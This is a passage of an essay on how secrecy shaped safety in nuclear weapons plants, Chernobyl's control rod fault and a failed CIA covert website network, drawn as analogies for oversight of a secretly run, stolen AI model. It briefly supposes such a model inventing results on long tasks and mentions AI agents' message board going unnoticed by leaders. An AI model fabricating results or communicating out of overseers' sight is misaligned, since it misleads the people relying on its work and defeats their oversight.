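Secrecy did not cause the crash or the poor design of the switches. The safety devices were early ones, and fear of a surprise Soviet attack kept the bombers flying round the clock. These patrols went on for another seven years, until B-52s carrying nuclear weapons had also crashed in Spain and Greenland (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Jones wrote his memo after the patrols ended, so publishing it could not have stopped them, but the government had its engineers' earlier work on the accident while the patrols continued. Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* reports the Guardian's finding that officials repeatedly denied in public that safety flaws had endangered American lives. People living under the flight paths had no way to check these denials.

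### Safer bombs that took years to arrive

In 1968 the Pentagon set the maximum acceptable chance of an unintended nuclear explosion at one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident such as a crash or fire. These figures come from the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell.

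In 1972, Sandia developed a way to meet the limits. The electrical parts that set off the bomb sit behind a barrier that power can cross only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when somebody enters a code, and the other when it senses motion like that of a real flight to the target. A separate part, the weak link, fails early in a fire and leaves the bomb unable to detonate.

Sandia's tests suggested that each strong link would wrongly let power through in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is below one in a million, which meets the limit. Independence is hard to guarantee, and at Goldsboro one event had defeated several safeguards together. Jones thought that a disintegrating B-52 would release its bombs almost as it would in a real attack. A falling bomb might therefore trigger the motion sensor in the new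 design too, but the fall could not supply the code.

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977. By 1973 engineers had identified ways to make older weapons safer, but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984. Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) follows Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who spent much of his career pressing for the refits. At the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the new system.

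Older weapons stayed in service until their replacements were ready, mainly because the refit programme had a limited budget and gave priority to building new ones. The people who made that choice had clearance to read the warnings. Secrecy did harm less directly, by preventing Peurifoy and his colleagues from taking their case to anyone outside the programme.

The history of the SRAM-A missile suggests how much outside scrutiny mattered. Bombers on alert near runways carried the missile, and from 1974 people inside the programme warned repeatedly that a fire or crash could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In May 1990 officials discussed the problem publicly before a Senate committee and maintained that all the weapons were now safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that testimony from the directors of the three weapons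 laboratories undercut this claim. The next month the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took the missile off the alert bombers.

Sixteen years of private warnings had not achieved that. Publicity was probably not the only cause, since the Cold War was ending and the missile mattered less. In the previous three years, three-dimensional computer simulations of explosions had also shown that some warheads were riskier than designers had believed, and that the earlier two-dimensional models could be badly misleading. No outsider could have found that error in 1974, because nobody had the computers needed.

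### What the Drell panel found and changed

Congress asked for the Drell panel in June 1990, after the safety problems had become public. Its other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the physicist Charles Townes. All three had advised the government for years and could read secret documents, so the panel was only partly an outside body. But it answered to Congress, which published its report except for the discussion of individual weapons.

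The panel found that officials had left serious problems unattended for at least a decade after learning of them. Two internal reviews, in 1985 and 1988, had already reached much the same conclusion, and the government had set up new committees in response. The panel thought these committees had a conflict of interest. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that examined its safety. Most of the groups' members usually reported to that service, and an officer who objected to a weapon risked his career.

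The panel proposed "Red Teams" for every weapon. Members would have to be people who had not helped develop the weapon they examined, and a team could go directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if the designers rejected its findings. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that advocates of a weapon would have to show that it was safe.

The panel's hardest case was the W88 warhead on the navy's Trident II missile. Conventional high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while a safer "insensitive" explosive needs 1,200 to 1,300. The safer kind has two-thirds of the energy per pound, so with it the missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight or lose perhaps a tenth of its range. In 1983 the designers chose the conventional explosive because they considered the safety gain insignificant at sea. The panel asked for an immediate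 review, which it thought should weigh changes in public attitudes as well as military needs.

The navy kept the W88 with conventional explosive. Other problems disappeared as the arsenal shrank, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert. In its 1995 *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, accepted that retirements and other steps had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. Many of those weapons would have been retired anyway after the Cold War ended, so it is hard to say how much the panel itself achieved.

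### No accidental nuclear explosion

One objection is that the American system worked. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and the Drell panel found that none had scattered plutonium between the end of the airborne patrols in 1968 and its 1990 report. Engineers working in secret invented the strong links. The programme also kept two rival design laboratories so that each could check the other's weapons. A service with one stolen model could imitate this by setting up competing teams.

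This deserves weight, but the record is short. A Pentagon summary from 1981 lists 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that none of the 32 would have caused one (0.91³² ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with a risk tens of thousands of times higher than the one in a million that the Pentagon required. In some of the early accidents the bomb did not have its nuclear core fitted, so those accidents provide no evidence about the risk. The panel itself warned that success, and luck, should not lead to complacency.

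### Hanford and the Green Run

The factories that made the bombs' nuclear material did far more damage than the bombs. In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the plants from the army's wartime Manhattan Project. Companies such as General Electric and Du Pont ran the plants day to day, but the commission decided how much to produce, wrote the safety rules and judged whether the companies had followed them. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian power stations to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 and continued to regulate its own plants.

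The first plutonium factory was at Hanford, in Washington state. Its workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which released radioactive iodine-131 into the air. They normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first and passed the gas through scrubbers that removed about 90 per cent of the iodine. In December 1949 they deliberately skipped both steps because the air force wanted a strong source to test whether it could detect Soviet plutonium factories from their emissions.

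Workers dissolved the fuel for this "Green Run" after only 16 days. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter was left, compared with about 0.04 per cent after the usual 90 days. Turning off the scrubbers increased the release another tenfold, to about 6,000 times what the same fuel would have given off under normal practice. About 8,000 curies went up the chimney. The weather was worse than planned, and the plume hung over the area for days.

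These details come from the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994. Some vegetation near Hanford contained 400 times as much iodine as was then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to staff negligible but said his safety division would resist a repeat. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the release had exceeded Hanford's own limits in places.

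Secrecy did less harm here than the story suggests. Hanford had already released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, mostly because the government was in a hurry for bombs and knew little about the hazard. The Green Run added about 1 per cent. Nobody knew in 1949 that people absorb most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass, so a public warning would probably have left out the most useful advice. By then the AEC had also cut daily emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak without any public pressure, so an operator that takes safety seriously can evidently improve a great deal in private.

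But secrecy did block some precautions. During the war Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because it would have broken security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, posed as an agriculture department scientist to measure iodine in the thyroids of local farm animals without the farmers knowing. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish for many years, partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium it made and partly because it feared the public reaction.

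The committee distinguished keeping a danger secret from keeping its purpose or methods secret. Without mentioning Soviet factories, the government could have warned people near Hanford about a release so they could stay indoors or change what they ate. A service hiding a stolen model would find it harder to give such a partial warning.

The committee also looked for the benefits of the Green Run. Classified histories of air force atomic intelligence never mention it, and a 1952 report on detection methods mentions it only in a list of times crews had used a particular instrument. The project may have produced little, and at the time nobody outside it could ask whether the information was worth the exposure. According to a staff paper for the committee, held by the National Security Archive, later rules would have required a public hearing for such a release but exempted this one because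 the programme was secret.

### Classifying to avoid lawsuits

The radiation committee found that security was not the only motive for secrecy. By April 1947 doctors had injected 17 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it, not to treat them. In December 1946 a senior medical officer recommended releasing one report on the injections, since the security rules allowed it. An AEC declassification officer overruled him in February 1947, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow (ACHRE).

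The practice went beyond one official. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes another AEC memo from that year, which ordered staff to withhold any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to stamp such work "secret". The commission told the public that it classified information only for national security. In 1947 it also adopted a rule that patients must give informed consent, but it hardly circulated the rule among its own researchers. It then apparently used the rule as a reason to keep secret the older experiments that had broken it.

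The secrecy had practical consequences for safety as well as moral ones. A 1950 report on the injections provided the data for widely used safety procedures for plutonium workers, but outside scientists could not read it until 1971. Patricia Durbin, a Berkeley researcher who had pressed for its release, then published a new analysis of the data.

The committee accepted that the Green Run's purpose had needed protection, and found very few cases after about 1950 in which officials had classified the existence of radiation research on people. But it also found that officials could move the line between secret and public information without anyone noticing (ACHRE). The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that details of 250 deliberate radiation releases near Pueblo lands in New Mexico stayed hidden until 1994. National security, embarrassment and legal liability could all give the operator of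 a stolen model reason to hide the same accident, and a later investigator might struggle to tell which was the main one.

### Savannah River

The reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear explosions. In the autumn of 1988 two congressional committees published a memo that a plant supervisor had written to his superiors at Du Pont three years earlier. It lists 30 incidents between 1957 and 1985, among them the melting of some fuel rods and a chain reaction that came close to running away. The Department of Energy said it had known nothing about the incidents until its inspectors looked into a power surge that August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*.

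Days later the department admitted that Du Pont had reported the incidents to it and to the AEC before it (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). Both statements may have been partly sincere. Physics Today reported that apparently only local and regional managers heard about Savannah River's troubles, while top officials were routinely not told. OpenAI's leaders similarly missed the agents' message board in 2026. Secrecy from the public prolonged the failure at Savannah River, because no reporter or legislator could ask the leaders questions that would have made them check their own files.

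According to an independent study from the 1980s, put online by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 2012), the department and Du Pont withheld information, mostly without justification. Some of it was not classified. William Lawless, a department engineer, wrote an unclassified report criticising the plant's waste storage, but his superiors never finalised it, which kept it from general release. His former boss told The Christian Science Monitor (*DOE and its own nuclear waste*) that the information was out of date and that Du Pont had already acted on several recommendations. Lawless replied that experts outside the department had lost the chance to evaluate the report.

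Production pressure and age caused much of the danger. Engineers had raised the average power of Savannah River's reactors from an original 378 megawatts to more than 2,000 by 1964. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the stockpile loses about 5.5 per cent of it each year, and officials feared that a long shutdown would leave warheads short of it. In 1987 a congressional investigation found that the Reagan administration's weapons build-up had overwhelmed safety at the ageing plants (Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*). An open programme with the same demand for tritium would have been under the same pressure to keep old reactors running. But Savannah River, unlike civilian reactors, had no outside regulator that could shut it down.

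### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for bombs. Plutonium shavings can catch fire in air, and large fires broke out there in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a civilian research centre in nearby Boulder, took soil samples outside the plant's fence and found plutonium. The AEC confirmed the contamination but explained that most of it came from drums of contaminated oil that had been leaking in an open yard for years, not from the recent fire.

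An outsider looking for the effects of one accident exposed another that the operator had not told the public about. He could do this because plutonium spreads beyond a plant's fence, where anyone can collect soil. Most errors by a secret AI model would leave no such trace. Secrecy kept the people living downwind from learning about the leak, but it did not cause the fires, which had more to do with flammable materials and poor fire protection in a plant built for output.

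In June 1989 the FBI, aided by information from insiders, raided the plant on suspicion of environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year, and in 1992 Rockwell, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The shutdown also interrupted production of the W88, which gave the Drell panel an opportunity to consider whether the warhead should be redesigned.

### An outside board for the weapons plants

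By 1988 the Chernobyl disaster had drawn attention to the weapons reactors, and the August power surge at Savannah River strengthened the case against self-regulation. The GAO told Congress that the Department of Energy should not be in sole charge of both producing nuclear material and ensuring safety, and called for a strong independent body. That September Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

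The Board has five members, all experts in nuclear safety, according to DNFSB's *Our Mission and History*. It can investigate, hold hearings and demand information, including classified information, from the Department of Energy. When it makes a recommendation, the energy secretary has to accept or reject it and publish the answer. It must also report to Congress every year on unresolved safety problems (DNFSB). It cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's oversight. It also excludes the navy's reactors, whose operators had a strict safety system of their own.

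The Board shows that a government can open secret factories to outsiders without publishing bomb designs. It is harder to establish how much safer the Board made them, because the most dangerous work stopped soon after it began. By 1991 the government had closed all its traditional reactors for making plutonium and tritium, according to Physics Today. After nine years, the Board argued that its record made further outside regulation unnecessary (DNFSB). It may have been right, but it was defending its own role against possible rivals. An adviser with access and a duty to publish can apply pressure that a security-cleared committee reporting only to the secretary cannot.

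### Britain stops publishing

Britain, by contrast, became more secretive in 2017, when the Ministry of Defence stopped publishing the annual reports of its Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which checks the safety of nuclear submarines and warheads. The public had been able to read the reports for about a decade. The 2014–15 edition called a lack of skilled staff "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety" and warned that ageing submarines at the Faslane base in Scotland needed attention (The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*).

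In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, a minister cites national security as the reason for withholding the regulator's reports, and says that independent assessments still reach ministers, who hold those responsible to account. That is a fair point, because the regulator can still write reports that the public cannot see. An adversary might also learn something from a candid list of weaknesses in a submarine fleet. But the ministry had published such lists for years, and outsiders cannot examine its evidence that publishing them had become more dangerous.

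Peter Burt, a researcher who campaigns against nuclear weapons, asked for the 2015–16 report under freedom of information law. In December 2018 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such requests, accepted the national security argument but rejected the ministry's claims that release would harm international relations or the conduct of public affairs (ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2018)). A tribunal then let the ministry withhold the whole report. It reached its decision in September 2020 but did not release it until the following July, according to Peace News. Nick Harvey, a former defence minister, and Robert Forsyth, a former nuclear submarine commander, had given statements supporting Burt, so people with inside knowledge disagreed about the danger of releasing the report (The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*).

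Nobody has shown that withholding the reports caused an accident. Secrecy did not create the shortage of skilled staff, which began while the reports were still public and was not fixed by years of publication. But once the reports were withheld, outsiders could not see whether the shortage was easing. A published extract from the 2015–16 report showed that the regulator was itself short of staff and could not complete all its essential tasks. Ministers who rely on the regulator as the independent check presumably knew this, but voters and members of parliament without clearance could not follow it up in later reports.

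Edwards (2023) reported in *Westminster keeps nuclear secrets to avoid upsetting Scottish Government* that the ministry also declined in 2023 to disclose part of its reasoning for the secrecy, and that one of its concerns was "anti-nuclear arguments from the Scottish Government". This concern resembles the AEC's fear of public opinion in 1947. But because the British ministry admitted that the reports existed, it had to defend its secrecy before a commissioner and a tribunal that could have ruled against it.

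## The Soviet reactor fault that operators were not told about

Officials in the American weapons programme mostly hid dangers from the public, but in the Soviet nuclear power industry a warning about a reactor's emergency shutdown system did not reach even the reactor's operators. On 26 April 1986 an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency stop button, and within seconds the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night and radiation sickness killed 28 people over the next few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

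*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, is the main source for what the designers knew. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote it to update the group's 1986 report. It also reprints two Soviet investigations, one by a commission that Nikolai Shteynberg led for the state safety regulator.

### How an emergency stop could raise the power

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each split leads on average to k further splits, the reactivity is

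ρ = (k − 1)/k.

Power holds steady when the reactivity, ρ, is zero and rises when it is positive. About half of one per cent of the neutrons, a share called β, emerge seconds late. As long as ρ stays below β, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply many times in a second.

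Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type in which water runs past the fuel in vertical tubes through a large stack of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and absorbs few of them. Water absorbs more, so when it boils into steam, fewer neutrons are lost and reactivity rises. In an RBMK that had been running for some time, losing all the water would have raised reactivity by four to five times β.

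Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods of neutron-absorbing material, most of which entered from the top. The designers hung a length of graphite beneath most rods, which filled the channel and kept water out when the rod was withdrawn. This made each rod more effective. But the core was seven metres tall and the graphite was shorter, so a fully withdrawn rod left 1.25 metres of water at the bottom of its channel. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out while the absorber was only starting to enter at the top. For a few seconds the bottom of the core absorbed fewer neutrons, and the power there could rise. Engineers call this effect a positive scram, after their term for an emergency shutdown.

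The rods were also slow. At 0.4 metres a second, they took 18 seconds to go all the way in and about three seconds to push out the water at the bottom.

### Why low power and withdrawn rods made it worse

In most conditions the absorber entering at the top outweighed the loss of water at the bottom. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that inserting the rods reduced reactivity when neutrons were most plentiful at mid-height in the core, but increased it when they were scarcer there than at the top and bottom.

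Cutting the power after a long run tends to produce the second pattern. Fission leads, after some hours, to xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons strongly. A reactor at high power destroys xenon almost as fast as it forms, but when operators cut the power, xenon builds up, particularly in the middle of the core. The top and bottom halves of an RBMK could then run almost independently, so the top could be shutting down while the bottom sped up.

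Operators pulled rods out to keep a reactor running despite the xenon. Each fully withdrawn rod left another column of water at the bottom of the core, and having fewer rods in place made the reactor more sensitive to steam. Soviet engineers measured the remaining control by the operating reactivity margin, the equivalent number of standard rods still in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that with about 30 rods, an emergency stop cut reactivity strongly. With about 15, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds. With seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

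### Leningrad, 1975

The first RBMK to enter service, Unit 1 at Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactivity. The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had caused a fuel channel to fail. In May 1976 the Ministry of Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was responsible for the reactor's design and also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, set up a commission to revise the basic safety requirements for the RBMK. The resolution recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that the RBMK needed an additional, faster emergency system to counter the effect of steam, which a manufacturing defect alone would hardly have required.

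Shteynberg's commission concluded from these papers that the ministry's experts had understood the design was at fault, and that nobody had told the people in charge of running RBMKs. The Leningrad operators had worked with a margin well below 15 rods before their accident. The IAEA found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident.

### The measurement at Ignalina

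In November and December 1983, engineers starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, tested individual control rods and found that lowering one from its highest position raised the reactivity. NIKIET (1984), a letter from the Moscow institute that designed the RBMK, reported that the rise occurred over the first 1.5 metres of travel for manually controlled rods and the first 2.5 metres for automatic ones. Engineers found the same effect during the startup of Chernobyl Unit 4, which it later helped to destroy.

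On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the effect was extremely dangerous. It described how an emergency stop could add reactivity after a cut to half power, and thought a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

NIKIET's letter followed on 2 February 1984. Even in this correspondence the institutes appear under post-box numbers, and the modern translator could not identify the organisation that received the letter. The designers proposed that operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Shteynberg's commission found this too weak because it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, when the operating manual already required 15.

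According to the IAEA, the designers did tell all the RBMK plants about the problem and the restriction they intended. But nobody put the restriction into the operating manuals, and the designers did not change the rods. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise. In December 1984 a national council approved proposals for bringing older RBMKs closer to the safety rules, but the experts who drafted the proposals overlooked some of the characteristics that later contributed to the accident.

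### What the operators had been told

The manual at Chernobyl told operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods. It described the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and did not mention that with too few rods the emergency stop might fail or make matters worse. The control desk had no gauge for the margin, which a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate. No rule forbade running at low power.

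The operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts, out of a maximum of 3,200. On the afternoon of 25 April the electricity grid controller in Kiev asked for a delay, so the reactor ran at half power for hours longer than planned. At 00:28 on 26 April its power fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. The operators withdrew control rods to raise it again, reached only 200 megawatts, and decided to go ahead with the test anyway.

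The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency stop, and investigators never established why. Three seconds after that, alarms sounded for a rapid rise in power. The falling graphite needed about that long to push out the water at the bottom. The power reached around 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. Fuel channels burst, and the rods jammed halfway down. Engineers later calculated from a data tape that the margin had been eight rods just before the test, a figure the crew had not had.

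### How the blame shifted

The Soviet government had concealed earlier disasters, such as the nuclear waste explosion near Kyshtym in 1957 and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Chernobyl's fallout landed across Europe. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation in Vienna attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and based their first report on it.

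The delegation did not mention the fault in the rods, although people at home had already raised it. V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, on 1 May 1986, and to the country's leaders on 9 May, blaming the design of the core and rods. In June the council that reviewed the accident attributed it only to staff errors. Aleksandrov chaired that council, and his institute shared responsibility for the reactor.

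Foreign analysts took about a year to identify the fault, which the designers had known about since 1983. The Soviet data from Vienna were incomplete but included rod positions and the distribution of power. Some analysts found that steam alone could not easily explain so fast a surge, looked for another mechanism and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

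INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators. The 1986 report had said that safety rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The staff had the chief engineer's approval to disconnect the emergency cooling system, as the rules required, and disconnecting it did not affect the accident. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown that, according to the 1986 report, would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 found that procedures required them to block it, and that the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

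The IAEA still considered some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", above all changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, argued that even the revised account was inaccurate, and disputed its claim about where the water had started to boil. He was the plant's deputy chief engineer and had been in charge of the test, so he had a personal interest in the answer. Experts also disagree about the cause of the surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view that boiling started the surge as the pumps slowed, and another that the rods did. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor.

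### A warning that stopped inside the programme

Secret programmes often use compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information their own task needs. It works badly when nobody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The RBMK's designers knew about the control rod fault, but the operators, who decided from hour to hour how many rods to withdraw, did not know that withdrawing too many could make the emergency stop raise the reactor's power. Both groups worked inside the programme, so it could have warned the operators without telling the public anything.

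The problem was also missing from the official paperwork. Soviet rules required a reactor's designers to list every departure from the safety regulations, so that somebody could approve each one and work out how to compensate for it. Shteynberg's commission found many departures in Unit 4's design, but the documents listed none, so officially the operating manual had nothing to compensate for. Until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

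An intelligence service running a stolen AI model would have reason to divide its staff in a similar way. The engineers who test the model might learn that it invents results on very long tasks, while the analysts who set those tasks in another department never hear of it. The service might also tell the analysts that it built the model itself. They could then read a published warning about the original without knowing that it applied to their own system. Secret operators can benefit from open research only if the people who know which model they have also know how their colleagues are using it.

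### How far the comparison goes

Chernobyl was a civilian plant that everyone knew existed. The evidence that compartmentalisation kept Soviet operators uninformed is strongest for the Leningrad accident, where the official cause was misleading and operators never learned the real one. A letter about the control rods did reach the plants, so that failure looks more like neglect than a rule of secrecy. The IAEA mostly blames poor communication and a weak safety culture across the industry. Open organisations can also lose warnings, as Babcock & Wilcox did before Three Mile Island.

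Money and pride played a large part in the delay. The reactor responded dangerously to steam partly because it was designed to get more energy from each load of fuel. The emergency system's designers wanted it to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, because a sudden shutdown would disturb the electricity grid. Senior designers kept insisting that the RBMK was extremely safe. They may have believed it, since they never calculated how severe the fault's consequences could be, and the three-dimensional computer models they needed became available only shortly before the accident.

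Openness alone would not have been enough to fix the hardware, which took money and factory time. After 1986 the Soviet authorities replaced the control rods with an improved design, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate set of 24 fast rods. *The Characteristics of the RBMK Core* (Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues, 1993) describes the installation of 80 fixed neutron absorbers in each of the remaining reactors to make them less sensitive to steam. Other changes needed only new instructions and minor adjustments. Less than six weeks after the accident, the designers announced two rules that they could have issued in early 1984. Operators had to keep a margin of at least 30 rods instead of 15, and most rods had to stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

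It is uncertain whether the Chernobyl crew would have obeyed. On 25 April they ran the reactor below the existing limit for more than six hours, although the manual required them to shut it down. But they thought they were risking an uneven spread of power, and Shteynberg's commission believed they might have acted differently if they had understood the danger. The best time to act on that knowledge would have been 00:28, when the power collapsed and they could have abandoned the test. The commission thought that from about 00:30 it may have been impossible to use the emergency stop without damaging the core.

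## CIA programmes that lacked outside review

An intelligence service can hide a whole programme, so its record is a closer guide to how someone might run a stolen model than that of the Soviet ministry, which could hide a fault in its reactors but not the power stations. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has counterintelligence officers, who look for enemy infiltration, and an inspector general, who reviews the agency's work and investigates complaints. Since the 1970s, congressional committees have also overseen it, mostly behind closed doors. In three cases that later became public, someone inside the agency caught the problem or could have.

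### Fake websites for informants

For about ten years, until 2013, the CIA gave many of its foreign informants websites for sending it messages. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), two Reuters journalists, describe one that looked like a Persian football news page. When Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer, typed a password into its search bar, a hidden message window opened. Officers assigned each site to one informant, so that if Iran caught one, it could not find the others through him.

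The agency undid this precaution by buying space for the sites in bulk. Many had consecutive internet addresses, and their code was similar. Anyone could right-click on the football page and find labels such as "message" and "compose" in its code. A hostile intelligence service that found one site could look for others at nearby addresses, then wait to see who visited them.

Iranian agents arrested Hosseini at Tehran airport in late 2010, and he spent almost ten years in prison. Iran announced in 2011 that it had broken up a ring of 30 CIA spies, according to Intel Today's *US National Whistleblower Day (July 30)* (2020). Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018) summarises reporting that Iran found the sites with ordinary web searches. Press reports put the deaths in China at more than two dozen.

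The websites may not explain all the losses. Some officials suspected that Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, had betrayed the agency's sources in China. But Dorfman writes in *On Agent Compromise in the Field* that many former officials he interviewed were adamant that Lee could not account for the scale of the losses. Of six jailed Iranians whom Reuters interviewed, only Hosseini had used the system, so Iran clearly had other ways to catch spies. Nobody has established whether Iran and China worked together.

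### John Reidy's warnings

Former officials told Reuters that the CIA did not fully understand the problem until 2013. John Reidy, a contractor who helped choose intelligence targets and handle an informant, says he reported it years earlier. He makes this claim in *Appeal of John A. Reidy* (Reidy, 2014), a complaint about his treatment. The CIA blacked out many passages of the complaint, including any description of the system. According to the National Security Archive (2018), which collects declassified documents, outsiders understood the significance of his case only after Yahoo News connected it to the failed websites in November 2018.

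According to Reidy, sources abruptly stopped communicating, and by 2007 he had concluded that the agency had a "massive intelligence failure". He and his boss told senior managers that several cases were compromised. Reidy wrote at least 25 recommendations, but the centre that paid for the operations adopted none of them. It also told him to put the most damaging information in files that few people could open. He and his colleagues went to the counterintelligence office several times, but it said it lacked the resources to investigate. Soon afterwards the centre took over final authority for the operations.

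Reidy lost his contract and left in January 2009. The next year former colleagues told him that more than 70 per cent of operations had been compromised. In 2011 he showed his old warnings to an employee who was joining the agency's task force on the losses and had believed the problem was recent. He says the task force then told his former boss that it would omit the evidence because it suggested that senior managers had known.

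The formal channels did little better. Reidy had complained to the inspector general in 2009 and 2010, but mainly about contracts, so the office's inaction is weak evidence of how it would have treated the warning. In November 2011 the House intelligence committee asked to speak to him. His employer fired him five days later, citing a conflict of interest because he owned a company. The CIA's inspector general found that the employer had been discussing his dismissal before he mentioned the committee. Reidy testified for about three hours, after which the committee left the investigation to the CIA.

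A second inspector general, who covers all the intelligence agencies, sent Reidy's case back because the CIA had not shown that it had finished its own inquiry, according to Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*. Five years after he appealed, Reidy was still waiting for a decision.

Reidy had a personal grievance, and the CIA has not published its side. He may have remembered his warnings as clearer than they were. But he says they are in dated internal cables, which an investigator with clearance could check. His account also fits what happened to the American bomb safety committees, whose chairmen came from the service that wanted the weapon. In both cases, the people with the authority to act on a warning had an interest in rejecting it.

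### What outsiders could find

Reuters took Hosseini's football site to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The group started with that address alone and used only public material, such as old scans of the internet and archived web pages. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reports 885 sites, in at least 29 languages and aimed at 36 or more countries, which the group had high confidence the CIA had used. Reuters gave a lower count of more than 350, and a second analyst confirmed the findings.

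The number of sites matters because they were linked, so finding one could lead to hundreds more. Suppose a hostile service had a 1 per cent chance of noticing any given site, independently of the others. With two dozen unlinked sites in Iran, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁴), and each discovery would expose one informant. With 885 linked sites, the chance of somebody finding at least one would be above 99.9 per cent.

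Citizen Lab had the advantage of knowing that its first site belonged to the CIA, but an intelligence service that had caught an informant with such a site would have known the same. The researchers thought a motivated amateur who knew one address could have mapped the network while it was running. The CIA could have hired someone to try this without disclosing any informant's name.

Exposing the sites in a newspaper in 2009 would have been dangerous, because any government could then have looked for their users, including those it did not yet suspect. Even in 2022, Citizen Lab found sites linked to people who might still be working for American intelligence, some of them abroad, so it withheld its full methods and planned to give limited details to government oversight bodies. Contacting informants after their release can also endanger them, since Iran would probably be watching. A former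 senior officer told Reuters that sometimes "the best answer is to leave them alone".

That is a good reason to keep such a fault out of the newspapers until the agency has shut the system down and warned its users, but it does not rule out review by people who are independent of the programme and can keep a secret. Secrecy also did not prevent the agency from warning its sources once it knew. Dorfman describes a CIA officer who arranged dangerous last meetings in China, handed out cash and begged informants to leave. Earlier attention to Reidy's warnings might have allowed more such meetings.

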